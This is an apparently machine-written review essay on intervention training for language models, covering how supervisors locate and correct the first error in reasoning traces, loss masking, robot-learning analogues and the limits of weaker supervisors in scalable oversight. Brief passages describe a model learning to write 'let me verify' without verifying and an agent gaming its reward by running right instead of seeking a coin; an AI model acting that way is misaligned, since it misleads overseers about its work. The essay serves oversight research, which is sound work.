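In mathematics, most of the first errors Gemini 2.5 Pro located for Yang and colleagues came after the fiftieth step, so a supervisor who always stepped in early would usually be correcting steps that weren't wrong. (Their paper gives the share as over 60% in one place and over 70% in another.) They argue that this makes hints taken from the beginning of a reference solution less useful, because such hints can't directly address a mistake that comes much later. A longer hint could, but the model might learn to rely on it.

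These figures depend on what counts as an error. Suppose a model is asked for the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰ and starts multiplying the whole number out. Its first false line is the value of 7²³, but the main problem began earlier, with the choice of method. Multiplying everything out was unnecessary because the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the pattern 7, 9, 3, 1, and 100 is divisible by 4, so the answer is 1.

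If the model makes a mistake in 2% of its multiplications, its chance of getting all 99 right is about 14%. Correcting the value of 7²³ leaves 77 multiplications and raises the chance to about 21%. Pointing out the pattern at the start makes success almost certain. But a supervisor looking for the first false statement will pass over the opening decision, because it contains no false statement.

Developers can instead look for the step where the chance of success falls most. They can estimate this chance by letting the model continue many times from each step, but 32 continuations from each of 50 steps would take 1,600 attempts for a single trace. This method also doesn't work on the hardest problems. On most of the 334 problems where Yang and colleagues tested their corrections, the model never succeeded even from the beginning, so the estimated chance of success would usually be zero both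 before and after the error.

Some evidence suggests that the text before the first error can be part of the problem. If this prefix were useful progress, the model should do better continuing from it than starting over, but in that test it did slightly worse. The difference is small enough to be chance, and it could also be that the model tends to repeat the same mistake when it continues from the same place. In the earlier experiment where Gemini located the errors, continuing from the prefix worked better than starting over. So bad openings may be common on the hardest problems without being the usual reason for failure.

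The supervisor can also change the approach without going back to the start. In the 7²³ example, the supervisor could replace the mistake with a decision to stop multiplying and look for a pattern in the last digits. Similarly, the correction about the Fibonacci word gave the model a new kind of sequence to consider. But InT's fine-tuning also makes the prefix more likely, so this 7²³ trace would teach the model to do 21 pointless multiplications before looking for a pattern. InT's filter would keep the trace as long as at least one continuation reached the right answer.

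Targeting the first false step is practical because a supervisor can check it. If the step gives a wrong value for 7²³, the supervisor can find and fix the error with a calculator. Calling an approach hopeless is a prediction about work that nobody has done yet, and a supervisor who can point out the pattern in the last digits has nearly solved the problem already.

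## Which parts of a corrected trace should the model be trained on?

InT makes the steps before a correction more likely as well as the correction itself, which is a good idea only if those steps were worth writing. Developers can choose differently, because fine-tuning doesn't have to count all of the text that the model reads. Leaving part of a trace out of the loss is called masking. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula:

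loss = −Σ mₜ × log π(token t | problem, earlier tokens)

Here mₜ is 1 for tokens the model should learn to write and 0 for masked tokens. A masked token still affects training because it stays in the input when the model predicts later tokens, but the loss doesn't include the model's prediction of the masked token itself.

A corrected trace for 17 × 24 can have four parts:

| Part | Text | What training on it makes more likely |
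|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4; 17 × 20 = 340 | Starting the problem this way |
| Error | 17 × 4 = 58 | Making this mistake |
| Correction | 17 × 4 = 68 | Getting this product right |
| Suffix | 340 + 68 = 408 | Finishing the problem this way |

The correction always counts toward the loss. It is harder to decide whether to include the prefix and suffix, since the model wrote both itself and both can be correct.

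### The prefix and suffix in InT

Yang and colleagues compared several versions of their fine-tuning on 235 problems, before any reinforcement learning. The "useful" corrections are those that passed InT's usual test of leading to at least one right answer.

| Text used for fine-tuning | Problems solved, of 235 | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix and correction, useful corrections only | 202 | 7.71% |
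| Prefix and correction, all corrections | 196 | 5.06% |
| Correction without the prefix | 162 | 2.87% |
| Prefix, correction and suffix | 111 | 2.31% |

The model solved 40 fewer problems when trained without the prefix, which fits the researchers' concern that it would then start its solutions differently. For example, it might write 17 × 24 = 10 × 24 + 7 × 24 and get 7 × 24 wrong, and knowing 17 × 4 wouldn't help. Supervisors could write corrections for many openings, but Yang and colleagues consider this impractical because there are too many of them and fine-tuning changes which ones the model uses.

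Yakovleva and colleagues got good results without training on the prefix, but they kept collecting new corrections, which could match the model's openings as those changed. InT collects corrections only once, so keeping the model close to its old openings is probably more important there.

Adding the suffix did the most damage. Yang and colleagues had expected copying one successful ending to narrow the range of endings the model tries during later reinforcement learning. The last two rows of the table offer some support for this. The two models have similar success rates, but the successes of the one trained on suffixes covered 51 fewer problems.

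Narrowing doesn't easily explain why the success rate fell from 7.71% to 2.31%, though. A model whose outputs had only become less varied might have solved fewer problems, but more reliably. The suffixes may also have contained poor reasoning, since only their final answers were checked. Long suffixes may also have made the short correction a smaller part of what the model learned from.

The model solved 6 more problems when it was trained without the corrections that never led to a right answer. That raised its success rate by half, but a difference of 6 problems could be chance. These corrections were dropped because they teach the model to write steps that don't help it reach the answer. The comparison doesn't include the model before fine-tuning, so it ranks the four versions but doesn't show whether fine-tuning did harm in any of them.

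### When the model's own text does harm

Lauffer and colleagues got a very different result with software agents. They normally masked the turns that the student took before the expert's takeover, because earlier work had found that training agents on their own text can make training unstable. They also tried including those turns, and separately tried keeping attempts in which an agent got stuck repeating itself:

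| Training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Student's turns masked | 17% | 40.0% |
| Student's turns included | 17% | 31.8% |
| Repetitive attempts kept | 11% | 36.4% |

(The smaller student's scores are from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems, and the larger student's are from SWE-bench Verified.)

Training the larger student on its own turns as well as the expert's removed almost all of the benefit of training on the expert's turns alone. The difference is 41 problems out of 500, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also had GPT-5 classify why submitted solutions failed. It attributed 41% of failures to not following instructions before this training, 24% after training with the student's turns masked, and 47% after training with them included. This suggests that training the student on its own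 turns reinforced its existing habits.

The smaller student scored the same either way. Training it on complete attempts of its own had also made little difference, so training on its own text may have had less effect on it. With only 300 test problems, a difference of a few points could also go unnoticed.

Masking the student's turns doesn't remove every problem. Repetitive attempts made up about 8.5% of the smaller student's data, and training on data that included them left the student worse than no further training. The student's turns were probably still masked in this test, in which case the harm came through the expert's turns. The smaller student's expert was an open model with 32 billion parameters, and Lauffer and colleagues note that such models can also get stuck in loops. They think repetition has an outsized effect because a long run of nearly identical actions keeps pushing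 the model in the same direction.

Training on a model's own text helps in mathematics and does harm in software, possibly because the text ends at different points. InT's prefix stops just before the first error that the supervisor finds. The software student's part stops at a random turn, whether or not something has already gone wrong. If the expert took over after line 3 of the multiplication, the student's part would include 17 × 4 = 58, and training on it would make that error more likely. Similarly, training on the 29 turns that the student spent failing to find a bug would teach it to repeat that unsuccessful search.

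Neither team tested this explanation directly. A good test would be to cut the agents' attempts just before the first mistake and compare training with and without the student's turns. Other differences could also matter. For example, the software traces mix the writing of two models, so training on both parts pulls the student toward its own style and the expert's at once. The larger student also got much worse when it trained only on its own successful attempts. That would count against the explanation if those attempts were mostly free of mistakes, but an attempt can pass the tests after many mistakes.

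Some indirect evidence suggests that mistakes are worth masking. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) masked the faulty turns in an expert's demonstrations and trained on the rest. They counted a turn as faulty if it produced an error message, except when the agent was reproducing a bug or running tests. Masking these turns raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 40.2% to 42.2% and a 32-billion-parameter model's from 50.4% to 52.6%. Each gain is only 10 or 11 problems, but masking also raised the two models' scores by 2.4 and 3.0 points when the researchers didn't sort the training tasks from easy to hard, so the benefit is probably real. The result is weaker evidence about a student's prefix, because an expert wrote these turns and error messages reveal only fairly crude mistakes.

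In translation, Zhang and colleagues found that training only on text outside the marked errors worked better than training on everything. They also tried ignoring all text after the first error, since an improved model should rarely write it. In the original multiplication trace, this would mean ignoring 340 + 58 = 398, which is correct addition but useful only to a model that has already made the error. Ignoring later text substantially improved English-to-German translation but had no clear benefit for Chinese-to-English.

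### Robots that learn from their own actions

Robotics researchers also have to decide whether to train on the actions a robot takes before a person steps in. HG-DAgger discards them. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that discarding them can change the robot's behavior so much that it starts making new mistakes, which is close to InT's reason for training on the prefix. Their method, intervention-weighted regression, keeps the robot's actions and samples equal numbers of robot and human actions for each round of learning. If there are 9,000 robot actions and 1,000 human ones, each human action counts nine times as much as each robot action.

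The robot threaded a rod in 87.3% of attempts with the new method, compared with 75.3% with HG-DAgger. On the coffee machine task, it succeeded in 87.5% of attempts with the new method and 69.6% with HG-DAgger. The new method also reached 87.3% on threading when trained on the data collected with HG-DAgger, so the improvement came from how it used the data.

Keeping the robot's actions was not enough without the equal weighting. When Mandlekar and colleagues pooled all the actions and sampled from them at random, success on threading was only 74.7%. InT doesn't give corrections extra weight, even though they are usually much shorter than the prefix. Giving them more weight might be worth trying.

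Equal weighting still includes the robot's mistakes. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, tried to exclude them with a system called Sirius. It gives no weight to the 15 actions before each takeover. These cover about two seconds, which was the average time their operator took to react. Sirius divides the data into four classes and weights them as follows:

weight = share of training the class should have / share of the data it makes up

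Human interventions get half of the total training weight, demonstrations keep their original share, actions just before a takeover get none, and the robot's other actions get the rest. If the data are 20% demonstrations, 10% interventions, 5% actions just before a takeover and 65% other robot actions, then each demonstration sample has a weight of 1, each intervention 5, each action just before a takeover 0, and each other robot action about 0.46.

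On two simulated tasks, the robot did worse when the researchers treated the last moments before a takeover like any other robot actions. Similarly, the two language-model results could be consistent if the learner's own actions are useful until something goes wrong. However, the two-second window is only a guess at when the mistake began. If the robot went wrong ten seconds before the takeover, Sirius still trains on eight seconds of bad actions. With text, this guess is unnecessary if a supervisor can find the first error.

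### Should the error stay in the trace?

InT deletes the error, so the model learns to write 17 × 4 = 68 straight after line 2. Developers could also keep the error but mask it, so that the trace reads "17 × 4 = 58. No, 17 × 4 = 68." These versions train different probabilities:

- Deleting the error raises π(17 × 4 = 68 | lines 1 and 2).
- Keeping it raises π(No, 17 × 4 = 68 | lines 1 and 2, 17 × 4 = 58).

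Only deleting the error directly makes the model less likely to write 58. Teaching the model to catch the error changes what it does after writing 58. Suppose the model writes 58 in 60% of its attempts and never notices. If deletion lowers this to 10%, 10% of attempts still go wrong. If the model instead learns to catch 80% of these errors, 12% go wrong. With both, 2% go wrong.

*Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) draws the same distinction for robots. A person stops the robot and tells it what it should have done, such as moving left to reach a jar of sauce. A language model then chooses better actions for the moments before the stop, and the robot trains on those. The researchers argue that these replacements teach the robot to avoid the mistake, while a person taking control only shows it how to fix the mistake afterward.

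Keeping and masking the error has become a common choice. *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) does this with an agent that looks for information in long videos. Its training data include deliberate wrong turns, but the loss covers only the good moves, including the one that gets the agent back on track. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) also keeps the error, and trains the model to prefer a correction to the next wrong step:

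loss = −log σ(β × [gain(correction) − gain(next wrong step)])

The gain is how much training has raised the log-probability of a piece of text compared with a fixed reference model. σ turns the difference in gain into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly that difference counts. In the multiplication example, the model would learn to prefer "No, 17 × 4 = 68" to "340 + 58 = 398" as the continuation after 58.

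Masking the errors left in a trace made almost no difference when Ye and colleagues trained models from scratch. With an error planted before about half of the steps, average accuracy was 97.5% without masking and 97.7% with it. They suggest that training on the errors did little harm because the errors were random. If half of the examples have an error at some step, but the errors are spread evenly over eight wrong values, each wrong value appears only about 6% of the time, and the right value is still by far the most likely. A model's own errors are often less varied. It may write the same wrong value, such as 58, again and again, and training on that would strengthen that particular mistake. This could be why masking mattered for Lauffer and colleagues' larger student, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

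Training a model on errors and their corrections can improve accuracy much more than letting it retry. Ye and colleagues also built a system that went back one step and tried again whenever a detector with over 99% accuracy found an error. On one set of hard problems, this raised accuracy from 78% to only 80%, while training on errors and corrections raised it to 95%. Tsui found that fine-tuning on such traces removed 76% of the gap between how well a model corrects a user's errors and how well it corrects the same errors in its own replies.

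But a model can also learn to sound as if it is correcting itself without getting better at it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of self-correction, computing the loss only on the correction, and then altered the model's internal activity to push its answers off topic. With more of these examples in training, the model tried to correct itself more often but didn't succeed more often. The researchers kept altering its activity while it tried to recover, which may have limited how well any training could work. Wu and colleagues also masked their planted errors and saw little improvement, so masking doesn't make up for unrealistic errors.

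Developers can use both versions. The supervisor's work is nearly the same for each, so a single correction can produce one training example that omits the error and another that keeps the error but masks it.

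## Can a supervisor find the error without knowing the answer?

To give a useful correction, a supervisor must notice that an attempt failed, locate the first wrong step, and write a better one. A supervisor may be able to do one of these without the others. For example, someone who notices that 398 is the wrong answer to 17 × 24 may not know which line of the working is wrong, and even after finding that line may not know what to write instead.

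In intervention training, the known answer shows that an attempt failed, and the reference solution helps locate the error and correct it. Overseers of very capable systems would often have neither.

### What happens without a reference solution?

Yang and colleagues tested this on the same 334 hard problems as their other corrections. Their 4-billion-parameter model wrote corrections from its failed traces alone and then continued from them:

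| Who wrote the correction | Reference solution | Problems solved, of 334 | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the model starts over) | No | 40 | 0.098% |
| The same 4B model | No | 47 | 0.171% |
| The same 4B model | Yes | 80 | 1.56% |
| A 4B model specialized in reasoning | Yes | 73 | 2.65% |
| A 30B model | Yes | 101 | 2.87% |

Corrections made without the reference solution led to only 7 more solved problems than starting over, which could be due to chance, while corrections made with it led to 40 more. The gap was even larger for the success rate, which improved only about 5% as much without the solution as with it.

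Even this test made the supervisor's job easier than it would be in practice. The researchers had used the known answers to select failed traces, so the model never had to decide whether anything had gone wrong, and it could not spoil a correct trace.

The test also doesn't separate locating an error from fixing it. Fixing was probably a large part of the difficulty, since restarting the model just before the error, without a correction, hadn't helped.

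The 30-billion-parameter model wrote the best corrections, but it was correcting a smaller model and had access to the solution. In scalable oversight, the supervisor is usually weaker than the model it supervises. If corrections get better as the supervisor gets more capable, they should get worse as the supervisor falls further behind the model it corrects. This extrapolates from very few models, and the comparison did not include a smaller model correcting a larger one.

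Mathematical ability isn't all that matters, either. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning model often started solving the problem itself halfway through the comparison, or didn't mark its correction in the required way. Its corrections led to solutions for fewer problems than the ordinary 4-billion-parameter model's did, although a larger share of the attempts succeeded.

Intervention training turns known solutions into training data about a model's own mistakes. On this evidence, it is not yet a method of scalable oversight, because nearly all of the benefit depends on having those solutions.

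### How well do models and people locate errors?

Early results were poor even on simple tasks. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 reasoning traces from tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. The best model, GPT-4, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, 52.9% of the time. People without special expertise agreed with each other almost perfectly on the four tasks they labeled.

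Tyen and colleagues also had PaLM 2, the model that had written the traces, redo the first wrong step and continue from there. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, while redoing a random step corrected only 5% to 22%. So on these tasks, unlike on the olympiad problems above, the main obstacle was finding the error. Redoing a step works only if the model sometimes gets that step right.

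ProcessBench later extended the test to mathematics from grade school to olympiad level. According to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), its main score combines the share of correct solutions a checker accepts with the share of faulty solutions in which it finds the exact first error. A checker that approves everything therefore scores zero.

A reference solution doesn't always make errors easy to find. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating the first error in students' solutions even when they could see a correct solution. Newer models seem to be better at this kind of task, although they were tested on different benchmarks. In *LeanPRM* (2026), four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labeled the steps of mathematical proofs with 71.7% to 80.3% exact accuracy.

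Errors are harder to find in research mathematics. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that a proof can contain one false claim while every other step is valid, so it can look sound when it isn't. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 16 AI-written proofs that expert mathematicians had refereed. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the 24 errors in the referees' reports, and about a quarter of its objections matched none of those errors. The test included only proofs on which the referees agreed, so errors may be even harder to find in less clear-cut cases.

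They also collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that the authors hadn't noticed before posting but later corrected. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, missed about 40% of these errors even after eight tries.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives a more recent example. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors in an early draft of a number theory proof. A specialized checking system then found an error that affected three places in the draft.

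### Long agent transcripts

The most detailed results on agents come from Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Human annotators labeled the first mistake in runs of up to 200 steps, and six models tried to find it. The table below shows the best result for each kind of task. "Noticing" is the F1 score for deciding whether a run contains a mistake:

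F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged runs that contain a mistake, and recall is the share of faulty runs that the model flags. The last column is the score for flagging every run, calculated from the number of faulty runs in each set.

| Task | Exact first mistake | Within three steps | Noticing | Flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 26.8% | 48.7% | 69.9% | 67.5% |
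| Computer use | 32.3% | 54.2% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| Data analysis in biology | 63.2% | 84.2% | 80.0% | 54.3% |

The researchers conclude that noticing a failure is much easier than locating it. But on the two kinds of longer runs, the best models were barely better at noticing failures than simply flagging every run. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty software runs but, judging by the published figures, also flagged about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged fewer correct runs but missed 68% of the faulty ones. Newer models have since come out, so these scores probably understate what is possible now.

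*FALAT* (2026) used a more structured search through agent transcripts and identified the responsible step in 46.0% of automatically generated cases and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones.

People can find the first mistake in a run, but they do it slowly. The two annotators who marked each run had an agreement score of 0.73 on where the first mistake was, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tracing long runs by hand as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency, partly because finding the decisive step may require expert knowledge.

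In about 43% of failed runs, Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point, because the failure had built up gradually. A method that corrects one step has no obvious step to correct in such a run.

### What if the model restarts at its own guess?

Samanta and colleagues avoid the need for a written correction by having the model guess where its first error occurred and restart just before it. The model makes four new attempts from that point, and reinforcement learning favors those that succeed. The method builds on *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), which uses instructions telling the model that its answer is wrong and to look for the step where the error began, even if the failure became visible only later.

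Their theory shows why a good locator could be valuable. Suppose that at a share p of the points in the model's attempts, a better next action would raise the expected reward by at least τ. The numbers of samples that their guarantees require are:

random restarts: N / (τ²p²)

restarts with a perfect locator: N / τ²

N is the same in both formulas. If one point in ten is worth changing, p is 0.1 and the perfect locator reduces the requirement by a factor of 100. (This doesn't count the cheaper work of asking the locator which points to use.)

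The gains in practice were smaller. The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten sets of questions. Restarting at the model's own guess of where it went wrong beat the other training methods on six sets with the smaller model and seven with the larger. Restarting at a random step did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. On programming problems, restarting at the model's guess reached a given success rate two to three times faster than either alternative.

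The gains seemed to depend on how good the guesses were. In the programming experiment, about half of the restarts came at or before the first error, according to Claude Opus 4.5. After these restarts, at least one of four new attempts succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the restart left the error in the text. Errors may be easier to locate on easier problems, which could explain some of this difference.

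Counting restarts before the error as good also overstates the accuracy of the guesses, since a model that always went back to the beginning would score perfectly. Still, going back too far does less harm than not going back far enough, because the model can usually redo a few correct steps but may struggle to work around an error left in place.

The researchers list as a limitation that the method works only when final answers can be checked. The model can guess the error's location badly and still learn something, because the reward shows which new attempts succeeded.

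### What happens when the supervisor is often wrong?

Suppose a supervisor corrects 100 failed traces. It locates the first error in 60% of them, and 80% of its replacement steps are good ones. If the quality of a replacement is independent of whether the location is right, the results look like this:

| | Good replacement | Bad replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Right location | 48 | 12 |
| Wrong location | 32 | 8 |

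The 48 good replacements at the right location are useful. The 12 bad ones at the right location teach the model a new error.

The effect of the other 40 depends on whether they come too early or too late. Suppose they split evenly. The 20 late corrections leave the original error in the prefix, and since InT also trains on the prefix, training on them makes that error more likely. Of the 20 early corrections, 16 replace one good step with another, which does little harm but doesn't address the error, and 4 replace a good step with a bad one. In total, 48 corrections are useful, 36 are harmful and 16 make little difference.

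InT's success filter, which requires at least one right answer in 32 continuations, would remove most of the harmful ones. Say each continuation succeeds 5% of the time after a useful correction and 0.5% of the time after any other. The chances of passing are then:

useful: 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%

other: 1 − 0.995³² ≈ 15%

The filter leaves about 39 useful corrections, along with 5 harmful ones and 2 that make little difference. It discards 9 useful corrections but raises the useful share from 48% to more than 80%. It also requires the right final answer. Without that answer, all 36 harmful corrections go into training unless the supervisor can recognize its own mistakes.

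The independence assumption probably doesn't hold. Errors that are hard to find may also be hard to fix, in which case good replacements would mostly occur where the location is right. With the same two rates, the number of useful corrections could be anywhere from 40 to 60. More useful corrections wouldn't necessarily be better for oversight if the extra ones were all for easy errors.

A supervisor that misunderstands a theorem may also make the same bad correction every time the theorem comes up. Repeated errors like this could do more harm than the random ones that Ye and colleagues planted.

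The example also assumes that someone has already picked out the failed traces. Suppose the supervisor has to sort through 100 failed and 100 correct traces, and notices failures as well as GPT-5.5 did on software runs. It would flag 82 failed traces and 55 correct ones. At the same rates as before, about 39 of those 137 flagged traces, or 29%, would yield useful corrections.

False alarms matter more as the model improves, because more of its work is already correct. Tyen and colleagues found that rewriting the first wrong step sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one, since a trace can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. On a task that required tracking shuffled objects, they calculated that their procedure would raise accuracy to 68.6% for a model that started at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% for one that started at 99%.

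### What if there is no answer to check?

Much of the work that AI overseers care about, such as deciding which AI safety research is worth doing, has no reference solution. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two research proposals experienced safety researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

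With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so even the best result could be close to chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, its choices matched the experts' on only about 4 of the other 18. The researchers found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question give too much weight to how directly each proposal answers it.

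The human labels also took a lot of work. Agreement between researchers was 53% before they discussed the proposals in pairs. It rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only strongly felt judgments made after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which brought the estimate to 77%. The 92 pairs are therefore the ones experts found easiest to agree on.

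Choosing between two proposals is also easier than correcting one. To correct a plan, the supervisor would have to say which sentence makes it bad and what to write there instead. Discussion helped partly because some researchers had misread a proposal, but others disagreed about whether a technique would work. In those cases, it may be impossible to identify a first error until someone has done the research.

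Even when a reference solution exists, it may be wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including incorrect reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. A supervisor that relies on a wrong solution will look for an error in a correct trace and replace a step that was right.

### How could a weaker supervisor find errors?

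One hope is that a supervisor may be good at checking steps without being good at solving problems. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that models that are better at writing proofs are not always better at verifying them. Barkallah and colleagues cite the case of Gemini Deep Think, which performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs. If strong solvers can be poor checkers, a weaker solver might check proofs better than a stronger one.

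There is some evidence that a supervisor can find an error without knowing the answer. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model called Scout on 1,904 labeled agent runs. Scout located the first mistake in a run better than the much larger models in their comparison, including on biology tasks, which were not in its training data. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. But Scout learned from runs that people could label, so these results don't show how to train a checker for work that people can't judge.

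Dividing the work into smaller pieces also helps. Barkallah and colleagues had a model rewrite each proof as a set of short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion. The model then checked one module at a time, assuming the results that module relied on were correct. On the refereed research proofs, this raised the share of errors that GPT-5.5 found from 54% to 66%, while the share of unmatched objections stayed about the same. The difference is only about 3 of the 24 errors, but the method also did better on the larger set of published papers. It can fail if the rewritten proof differs from the original.

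The checker that found the error in the number theory proof is OSVerify, which Liu helped develop. One model proposes possible errors and another judges whether each is real, on the principle that errors are easier to confirm than to find. In a test on research problems, the researchers allowed each method to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs. OSVerify rejected 58.0% of the invalid ones, while a vote among 16 separate judgments by the same model rejected 35.9%.

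People can also confirm the errors that a critic flags. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven mathematics preprints from OpenAI, and experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after revision. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that human reviewers later found errors in 42%. Such a critic reduces how much people have to read, but they may never look at the errors it misses.

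Formal proof checkers give much stronger guarantees. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean would reject 17 × 4 = 58 and report the line where it appears. The checker doesn't need to find a proof in order to check it. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Lean file of reportedly about 17 million lines, far more than anyone could check by hand.

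Most reasoning isn't written in Lean, though, so it must first be translated, and a checker can only check the translation. In the evaluation of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, experts therefore assessed both whether its verdicts were right and whether its translations kept the students' meaning. The same issue comes up in research, where Liu reports a dispute over whether the formal statement in one of OpenAI's Lean-checked proofs about fluid flow captures the original problem.

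Lean may also reject a line only because it lacks a detail that a human reader would fill in, so the rejected line isn't always the mistake that a supervisor should correct. And Lean can't detect a poor choice of approach, such as multiplying out 7¹⁰⁰ to find its last digit.

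## Does the model learn the intended reasoning?

Even a perfect correction doesn't settle what the model learns from it. Training makes the replacement step more likely, and at least four different changes in the model could have that effect:

| What the model may learn | In the multiplication example | A way to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about one problem | 68 comes after "17 × 4 =" | Change the numbers |
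| A better step in similar situations | Carry the 2 from 7 × 4 = 28 | Set new problems that need the same step, and grade the steps |
| A habit of checking | Work out a product again before using it | Plant a wrong product and see whether the model fixes it |
| The look of approved reasoning | Write "let me verify" without verifying anything | Compare how often the model claims to check with how often it catches an error |

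A model can learn several of these at once, and all of them lower the training loss. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example of the same difficulty. A reinforcement learning agent was supposed to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and its behavior looked correct as long as the coin stayed there.

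Some evidence suggests that models learn from both the style and the content of a trace. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that small models can improve by training on model-written traces that all end in wrong answers, and often improve more than they do from correct human solutions. This is partly because the model-written traces are closer to the small models' own writing. But when the researchers deliberately added more errors to the traces, performance fell steadily, so the models weren't learning only style.

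### What InT shows

After fine-tuning on corrections, the model in the InT experiments assigned higher probability to corrections for both training and test problems. Yang and colleagues conclude that it had learned to produce similar steps by itself. The increase on test problems is evidence that the model learned more than facts about the training problems.

A rise in the average probability of a correction's tokens is weaker evidence that the model learned better mathematics, because corrections also have a recognizable style that the model could learn. For example, the correction about the Fibonacci word includes a question a teacher would ask, "Can you think of a way to construct such a sequence?" Suppose 30% of the tokens in a correction are stock phrases like this. If their average probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the mathematical tokens stay at 0.4, the average for the whole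 correction rises from 0.43 to 0.55. A useful control would be corrections written in the same style but with bad mathematics. If their probability rose just as much, the model would have learned mainly the style.

Yang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, on 32 training problems and 32 from IMO-AnswerBench. They counted the problems it solved at least once when given from 16 to 1,024 attempts at each. It did better than the original model throughout. Reinforcement learning can't explain this improvement, though it can explain most of the final gain on held-out problems.

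However, the grading covered only final answers, many of which are small whole numbers. A model that guesses the right number once in 500 attempts on average has an 87% chance of guessing it at least once in 1,024. The original model could also guess, so luck alone doesn't explain the difference between the two models, but the grading would not distinguish better guessing from better reasoning.

The most direct evidence about the InT model's reasoning is a comparison of its traces with the original model's on two unseen problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. On one, both models began with a wrong formula, but the InT model noticed that it gave a suspicious value for n = 3 and replaced it. On the other, both models worked out that certain even numbers had to be multiples of four, but only the InT model identified 12 as a possible exception, which led it to the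 right pattern. The InT model appears to have a habit of checking its work, though this is based on only two examples. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone might have picked up the same habit, but the comparison doesn't include one. Yang and colleagues leave to future work tasks that require every step to be correct.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Grading only the final answer can hide a large difference in the quality of the reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured this on grade-school problems with a 70-billion-parameter model. People checked solutions with correct final answers for wrong steps.

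One version of the model learned from those of its own attempts that reached the right final answer. It got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and 19.8% of its correct answers contained at least one wrong step. A version trained to copy human solutions got almost as many problems wrong, 22.3%, but only 11.4% of its correct answers contained a wrong step. Using a reward model to choose the best of many solutions lowered the share of correct answers with a wrong step to 12.4% for the first version and 4.4% for the second, so the gap was nearly as large. The best version overall reduced this share to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work.

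These rates are rough because the readers often disagreed. Counting only the errors that both readers found would lower the 12.4% to 2.1%, and counting every error that either found would raise it to 22.8%.

Another result from the same experiment is more encouraging for InT. A model trained to copy human solutions and then trained on final answers made about as few wrong steps as one trained only to copy them. So a model can keep good reasoning through later training on final answers. InT uses the same order, but its fine-tuning is very short and its reinforcement learning is long. The published scores also don't show how many of its right answers contain wrong steps.

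### A tutor that edits the reasoning

A proof gives stronger evidence of reasoning than a final answer does, because the argument itself has to be correct. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether corrections improve proofs. In its method, SPLICE, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, the demonstrator, writes the traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two cheaper Gemini models act as the supervisor, called the tutor in the paper. The student, the same 4-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues used, trains on the finished traces.

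For each problem, SPLICE works like this:

1. The tutor divides a reference solution into small parts.
2. The demonstrator reasons about the problem and writes up a solution.
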